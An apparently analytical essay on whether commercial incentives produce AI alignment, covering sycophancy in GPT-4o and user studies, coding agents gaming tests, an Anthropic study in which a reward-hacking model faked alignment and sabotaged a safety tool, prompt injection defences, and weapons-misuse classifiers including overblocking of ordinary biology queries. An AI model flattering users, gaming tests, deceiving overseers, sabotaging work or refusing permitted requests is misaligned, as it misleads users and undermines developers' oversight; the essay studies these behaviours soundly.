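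How much credit safety researchers deserve for RLHF depends on what would have happened without them. The formula they used to turn comparisons into scores comes from a 1952 statistics paper, and academics had been training software on human ratings since at least 2008, mostly without AI risk in mind. The commercial incentive was also very large. The reinforcement learning stage for the biggest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Once companies were selling access to language models, they seem unlikely to have missed for long an improvement that needed so little computing power. If so, the safety researchers brought RLHF forward, perhaps by a few years, but companies would eventually have developed it without them.

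The invention of RLHF therefore counts mostly as direct effort, with some help from academia, and only the spread and refinement of the method counts as a spillover. RLHF also advanced capabilities, because it turned language models into something hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, and the revenue helped to pay for stronger models. Whether speeding up this progress made the world safer depends on whether the extra years of practice with aligned products were worth more than the time lost, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

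### A popular update that OpenAI withdrew

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, is an unusually clear example of the same mechanism going wrong. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

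OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. OpenAI's training follows the steps above but combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data.

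Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't say in the post how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's tests before launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard evaluations of its behaviour, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company hadn't asked them to check for sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional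 reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. Despite the testers' unease, the company launched the update because of the users' positive response.

OpenAI's release process included safety checks that could stop a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users and answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. The company used its measures of deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block a release. It therefore had stronger barriers against some harms to third parties than against a fault that affected ordinary customers every day, which is the reverse of what a simple account of market incentives predicts.

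By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to treat problems with behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when quantitative results looked good.

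The company reversed itself within days without a regulator having to intervene, which is a fair point in favor of trusting the market, though publicity probably helped. Willison, a software developer, called the fault a big story in his blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and mentioned several journalists who were already looking to write about it. A model that praises everything its users say is easy to mock in a screenshot, but milder flattery, spread over millions of private conversations, doesn't attract the same attention, and the thumbs-up button still rewards it.

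### Whether users prefer to be flattered

If people dislike flattery, competition should remove it. The results of later experiments are less clear-cut and depend heavily on what the researchers compared the flattering model with.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

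The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a disapproving chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. People who talked to it judged themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

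Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval without a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include one. Its 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others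 to say it gave the most useful advice.

These results suggest that flattery sells. Two other experiments suggest that it stops selling at about the level that companies already supply.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. An "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. A baseline version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

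On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably, possibly because the writers found the task too easy for good advice to matter.

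In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants made some decisions after talking to an ordinary chatbot, some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest without talking to a chatbot. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot and said whether they would want the same one for a later task. The researchers acted on some of these choices.

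Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly worse. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that last difference was only marginally significant. They rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, more than twice the difference in usefulness between the more and less sycophantic chatbots.

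The results of the four experiments are more consistent than they first appear. People rate an AI that criticises them below one that supports them, but ordinary chatbots are already supportive, so adding more flattery doesn't improve ratings and may put people off. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that companies have already set their models near the level users like best. If they are right, competition won't increase sycophancy without limit, but it won't reduce it either, because a company that moved its model towards the objective version would risk lower ratings than its competitors.

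A warmer tone could change this. Naveed and Fain's prompts varied warmth along with agreement, so their participants may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its honesty. A model that disagrees kindly might keep both its accuracy and its ratings, which would let companies sell honest models without losing much business. This is probably the most useful thing for a company to test next.

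There is also disagreement about how much harm current levels of flattery do. The ordinary chatbot in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann raised more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. It still moved people away from that leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations in total, compared with having no chatbot. It also made people's errors smaller on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected chatbots to make people's choices more extreme.

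This may be because an agreeable adviser who mentions a few overlooked facts is still better than no adviser. Cheng and colleagues compared one kind of AI with another, and asked about quarrels, where people have more pride at stake and flattery could easily do more damage than in a decision about investments.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

The comparisons that companies use for training contain a weaker form of the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public collections of human choices between chatbot answers. On average, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on human feedback therefore encourages flattery in some cases but not all.

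A mild bias can still have a large effect, because the last step of RLHF can magnify it. If raters choose the agreeable answer over an equally good critical one 55% of the time, the formula for preferences gives the agreeable answer a lead of 0.2 points. Fully optimising the training objective multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e^(lead ÷ β), which is 7.4 for an illustrative β of 0.1. A model that initially gave the agreeable answer half the time would then give it 88% of the time.

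Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and other signals counteract this one. OpenAI described its main reward signal as having this effect, and the April update shows how quickly flattery can increase when that signal's influence weakens. An A/B test is a poor safeguard because the people in it have the same preference that caused the problem.

### What current models score

Naveed and Fain also ran their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini through published tests. The baseline row shows how the model behaves by default.

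| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Still correct after a user repeatedly pushes back | Accepts the user's framing of a situation | Clears both sides of the same dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

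By default, the model also matched the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, on tests where 50% would be neutral. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Other AI models graded several of these tests, so the percentages are less certain than they look. The company's larger models may also do better.

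Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern when they sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024, a period that includes the GPT-4o episode and OpenAI's promises to do better. The comparison dates from the spring of 2026 and covers only first replies to decisions about economics, but it gives no sign that competition is reducing flattery.

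The obstacle appears to be customer preference rather than a lack of technical knowledge. In the table, a paragraph of instructions raises accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%, while general knowledge is almost the same in every row. Any company could add that paragraph tomorrow, but the user studies suggest that its customers would like the product less.

Customer demand led to a large improvement here. To meet it, companies took a method that safety researchers had tried on simulated robots and used it to build assistants that do roughly what people ask and make up less. Garfinkel was right that companies would have to solve this much. But companies have a strong incentive to fix a fault only if customers can recognise it when they rate an answer, so the usual rule that companies fix whatever hurts their customers is too broad. Flattery hurts customers but survives because they rate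 an answer when they read it. The harm comes later, when they go ahead with a bad plan or fail to make an apology they owe, and by then it feels like their own decision.

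## Coding agents that cheat on tests

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and decides what to do next, often with nobody watching. These agents sometimes get a test to pass without solving the problem behind it, which is called reward hacking. The customer who pays for the agent is also the one harmed, and broken code is easier to notice than flattery. A company that pays for an agent to repair its billing software finds out when its customers still get the wrong bills, and it can switch to a competitor's agent.

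Some participants in online debates about AI safety go further, arguing that alignment is now the biggest bottleneck on selling agents. They expect most future revenue to come from agents that automate office work. A business buying such an agent cares a lot whether it leaks personal data or writes the expected test result into the code, and doesn't care whether it is engaging. Others reply that a company usually earns more by making its models cheaper or more capable. The first group answers that the easy gains in cost and performance are gone, so an extra month of alignment work may sometimes earn more.

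If alignment is the bottleneck, cheating should fall quickly once companies have agents to sell.

### How training rewards a shortcut

RLHF needs people to compare answers, but a computer can check code by running tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup. A developer gives the agent a public software project as it stood before a known bug was fixed, along with a description of the bug. The developer withholds a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. If the agent's version passes, the agent earns the reward, and training makes whatever it did more likely. No human has to judge the result, so developers can do this on a very large scale.

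Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that returns the nth prime number, and the tests check the 5th and the 10th. An honest agent writes a program that computes the primes and returns 11 and 29. An agent that cheats writes two lines that return 11 if the input is 5 and 29 if it is 10. Both programs pass and earn the full reward, but the second is useless for any other number.

Agents can also delete the tests or make the program exit early with a success code. Many training tasks come from real projects, so agents can look for the published fix, which may be in their copy of the project if its later history wasn't removed.

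Hard tasks reinforce cheating most. Let h be the share of attempts that solve a task honestly and c the share that pass by cheating. The proportion of rewarded attempts that are cheats is

c ÷ (h + c)

As an illustration, if c is 2%, cheats make up 2.5% of the rewarded attempts on a task the agent solves honestly 78% of the time, and half of them on a task it solves honestly 2% of the time. Developers can't avoid the problem by using only easy tasks, because a model learns little from a task it always solves.

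### Cheating rates since 2025

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on coding tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its code found the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. The code also disabled the mechanism that would have measured its real running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

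METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, where the model could see the entire scoring program. On one task in that collection, o3 eventually cheated in every run. A single model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the test, which makes it difficult to compare generations of models.

Developers' own figures have the same problem. Anthropic uses coding tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass counts as a cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the company's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of these tasks, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The newer model cheated less in both cases, but Anthropic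 chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. It also had to correct the numbers it had published for impossible tasks in the Claude 4 system card (Anthropic, 2025).

OpenAI reports a measure that covers more than cheating on tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed real coding tasks from its employees and looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate as about 0.25%, or 1 task in 400, which was higher than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI introduced new alignment tests for the later GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show.

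Outside testers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Claude models were an exception to this pattern and that another benchmark found the opposite pattern. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). The institute thought that training methods, including alignment training, had a substantial effect, which suggests that companies could reduce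 cheating if they tried.

Results from September 2026 suggest that some of them have, at least in coding. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten kinds of work. In most tasks, the agent could find a clue that led to an answer it wasn't supposed to use, such as a colleague's submission. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent tried to cheat. The overall figure also includes a score for sycophancy, which the researchers measured differently.

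| Agent | Software engineering | All ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |

GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing repair in the software tasks, but it opened or copied a competitor's work every time in the office tasks. One explanation is that OpenAI fixed the kind of cheating that coding customers and benchmark readers complain about, and the fix didn't spread to other work. The comparison is imperfect because the software tasks contained no planted clue. But if the explanation is right, the commercial spillover is narrower than the coding scores suggest.

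On matched tasks outside software, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than their successors. They found fewer of the clues and were less likely to use the ones they found.

The latest figures come from the testing company Gray Swan, which does private evaluations for AI developers but says it pays for its public ones itself. Gray Swan (2026) reported in December that five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, had cheating rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These companies compete for many of the same customers, so customer demand alone can't explain the gap. Astra's rate is also far below its 47% on CheatBench, so even the low rates depend on the choice of test.

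### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a reliable result. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

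| How METR scored runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the estimates a robust measurement. It did not think Sol was far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

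A year earlier, METR had written that reward hacking is harmful to users "and therefore to developers' bottom lines". OpenAI, which had made the main example in that post, o3, had a commercial reason to solve the problem before Sol but did not. METR's tasks may exaggerate the problem, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. But OpenAI's own figures from ordinary coding work also showed that Sol misbehaved more than the previous model.

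This counts against the claim that alignment is the main bottleneck. A fault can reduce a product's sales without stopping the company from selling it, and a more capable agent that cheats occasionally may be worth more to a customer than a weaker one that doesn't. Companies can also pass part of the problem on to users. In its system card for Sol, OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent during long coding tasks, although Transformer pointed out that the appeal of a highly capable agent is not having to supervise it.

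Some behavior that counts as cheating on a benchmark doesn't hurt customers. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, tested models in a standard set-up and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% in the standard set-up to 82.0% in the stricter one, so about a tenth of its passes had depended on something the stricter set-up removed. On another benchmark, Rogero reports, Cursor's automated reviewer classified 63% of the model's successful solutions as coming from finding a known repair. A business with a broken program may be delighted with a published repair, so developers have little commercial reason to train that habit away.

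### What the fixes have achieved

The most direct way to stop agents from cheating is to remove the opportunity. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes early experiments in which agents tended to cheat by downloading published fixes or recovering them from files in the training environment. Xiaomi responded by adding alignment data before this stage of training, preparing the environments more carefully, searching them for exploits, and auditing the agents' behaviour throughout. This is the kind of production alignment that the hidden-budget claim predicts, because a model that learns to look up answers gets worse at writing code.

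Sealing the environment stops agents from being rewarded for cheating, but they may still try to cheat. Gui cut off the network and deleted the later history of each project, yet nearly every model tested still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some searched the whole disk. Rogero writes that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands its agents were using to reach GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, the agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

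A second approach is to watch how the agent works. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team points out that tests can show whether a fix works but not whether the agent arrived at it legitimately. The team therefore had another model monitor the agent's whole sequence of actions during training. According to Rogero, this kind of monitoring, combined with penalties for suspicious actions, reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

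If a monitor catches only clumsy cheating, penalising the agent for what it catches rewards subtler cheating. OpenAI has seen models respond this way, and the danger is greater when developers penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. METR suggested using the monitor to find the weakness in the scoring program and fixing it, without punishing the model. This is slower, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid detection.

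Users can also ask the agent not to cheat, though this barely worked with o3. METR tested several additions to the prompt for one task, with 20 runs each. o3 cheated in 80% of runs both with no addition and with "Please do not cheat". The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. It was 70% when the prompt said the work would help Alzheimer's research, but with so few runs that drop could be chance. Reminders sometimes had a substantial effect on the newer agents that Phan and colleagues tested, but they didn't work reliably, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

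### The link from cheating to sabotage

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that reward hacking can be more than a quality problem, so fixing it might also reduce catastrophic risk. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the team began by giving a pretrained model some hints on gaming its rewards. Its training then took place in real coding environments. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) repeats two versions of this design on smaller models. One version describes the tricks in the model's instructions. The other trains the model on synthetic documents that mention them, to imitate what it might have learned from its training data.

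The Anthropic model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained or told it to deceive. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown, then claimed that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

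The hints make it hard to say how often this would happen in an ordinary training run. The researchers wanted the model to find the tricks so that they could study what followed, while developers want to avoid this. But the environments were realistic, and models in normal training do find tricks without hints. Phan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic experiment in which training on deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked simulated outside systems to get higher rewards.

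Anthropic tried two remedies. One of them, RLHF, made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when it was programming, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

The other remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to say that reward hacking is allowed. The model still learns to cheat, but The Decoder reports that this change greatly reduced the deception and sabotage, while strict warnings against hacking made them worse. The suggested explanation is that a model learns to be disobedient in general only when its cheating breaks instructions. Anthropic says it already uses the technique. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why it works and have found gaps in it, and its inventors recommend combining it with other defences.

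### What a commercial fix leaves behind

The study is the best evidence so far for the hidden-budget claim. Xiaomi and Alibaba have business reasons to stop their coding agents from cheating. If cheating in training can lead to deception and sabotage, every hackable environment they fix may reduce a catastrophic risk, even if no one at either company was thinking about that risk. The relevance rate of this work could be well above 1%.

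Critics can use the same results. In Anthropic's experiment, RLHF removed the misbehaviour that a chatbot's users would see and left the rest. Inoculation prompting permits visible cheating during training in order to prevent hidden misbehaviour. Customers can give a company a reason to fix cheating, but they can't tell it which fix also prevents sabotage. No customer would think to ask for inoculation prompting, and it came from researchers working on safety, so it counts as direct safety work rather than a commercial spillover.

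The lower cheating scores of late 2026 are therefore good news only if the models have become more honest. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Checking whether a model has done so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less often when they said they suspected a test of their honesty. This is mildly encouraging evidence against the idea that agents simply behave well when they think someone is watching, but it covers only suspicions they expressed.

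Publishing models' cheating rates should at least give developers a stronger commercial reason to lower them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* already discusses the rates as something for businesses to consider when choosing a model, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters he hoped its tracker would start a "race to the top". Developers can lower their rates either by making models more honest or by training them on situations that resemble the tests.

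## Defences against prompt injection and against biological misuse

Coding agents read files, web pages and messages that strangers may have written. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an agent drafting email replies might read invisible instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The main victim is the customer who bought the agent, whereas biological misuse endangers people who had no part in the sale.

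Developers use similar methods against prompt injection and biological misuse. They train the model to refuse, screen text with smaller models, and pay people to attack the resulting system. Because the two problems have different victims despite these similar defences, comparing them is a good way to see what customers will pay for.

### Keeping agents from obeying strangers

Web programmers faced a similar problem years ago, when attackers typed database commands into forms meant for names and addresses. They solved it by telling the database which parts were data. A language model has no such division, because it receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of text. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned in December 2025 that developers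 may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly. The agency thought defenders could at best make attacks rarer or less damaging.

Anthropic described its defences against prompt injection when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. During training, it shows the model simulated web pages that contain hostile instructions and rewards it for ignoring them. It also uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to scan all untrusted material and flag likely attacks. Human experts keep looking for weaknesses because they still find more inventive attacks than automated systems do. Microsoft marks untrusted text in the model's input, a technique called spotlighting. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which controls where information can flow so that protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

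Other defences limit what a hijacked agent can do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They recommend that a separate program check every action the agent attempts and refuse anything the company hasn't explicitly allowed. They say the agent should see only the records its user could open, and a person should approve high-impact actions. They also advise against giving one agent access to sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication at once.

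Many of the agents people want must be able to access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the model proposes actions and fixed rules determine whether they are carried out. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* calls this a particularly strong defence but says no mainstream agent software had adopted it.

### Lower success rates and persistent attackers

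In August 2025, Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model operate a web browser, and reported that 23.6% of prompt injection attacks succeeded without safeguards. It later published results from a different test that separate the effect of training from that of the surrounding software. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. The newest safeguards cut the rate to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and from 13.8% to 2.0% for the older Sonnet 4, which left Sonnet 4 safer than an unprotected Opus 4.5.

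A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. In a test by Gray Swan, a single strong attack beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. Rates for competing models were as high as 92%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after n attempts would be

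1 − (1 − 0.047)^n

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some attacks fail however often the attacker repeats them.

Results also depend on the agent's environment. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

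Opus 5, released in July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that it failed in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, its failure rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and real attackers will look for scenarios that the test left out. More training may not be enough. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may only repeat the same attack.

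### The market for protection

Anthropic had a direct commercial reason to do this work. In August 2025 it said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before making the browser extension generally available. It later cited the improvements as a reason for offering the extension to all Max plan subscribers. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than its other test scores (quoted in Willison, 2026).

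Security firms and cloud companies sell protection too. Microsoft offers a prompt injection filter called Prompt Shields alongside its cloud security product. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mick McNeil, the head of an AI agent company, as saying, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". A bank that remains responsible for its agents' mistakes has a good reason to pay for better protection.

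These products show there is a market but not how large it is, and buyers don't seem very demanding yet. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by June 2026. Anthropic had published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI had published one evaluation, covering connections to outside services, and Meta had published one covering agent tasks. Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. If large customers refused to buy without such results, more developers would presumably publish them.

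Demand for defences against prompt injection could grow quickly after a major theft. SC Media notes that most well-known examples of these attacks are still research demonstrations, although Google found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025.

### How classifiers block help with weapons

Biological safeguards have to stop a user who is deliberately trying to get dangerous help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method Anthropic developed for this:

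1. The developer writes a constitution, a list in plain language of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model uses the list to generate many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, which the developer translates and rewords for variety.
3. The developer trains two classifiers on the examples. The input classifier checks the user's request, while the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it.

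At each step, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical.

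Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on questions about chemical weapons. With it, the model refused over 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic also rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%, which is a large expense for a feature few customers would ask for.

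*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that takes far less computation to run. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that estimates danger from numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious conversations go on to a separate classifier, which considers the request and the answer together. The table compares the older design with three newer ones. A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the weapons questions.

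| System | Running cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Most of the last saving follows from simple arithmetic. If checking a conversation with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, a first stage that takes a third of a unit and passes on 10% of traffic brings the average to 1/3 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. A probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the average is about 0.055 units. That is an eighth as much, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

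The gain in robustness is less certain. The last system had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four serious failures, so luck may account for some of the difference. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.38% in the earlier study to 0.05%, but the older system in their comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

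Even a 0.05% refusal rate means one refusal in every 2,000 exchanges, and nearly all of those refusals will be mistakes if dangerous requests are rare. If one request in a million were dangerous, the system would make about 500 refusals for every dangerous request.

### The price of caution

Anthropic accepted far more mistakes when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company thought the model could give a weapon-maker help they could not find elsewhere, so at launch Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that about 5% of ordinary queries set off the safeguards, which also covered cybersecurity and AI development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports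 that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

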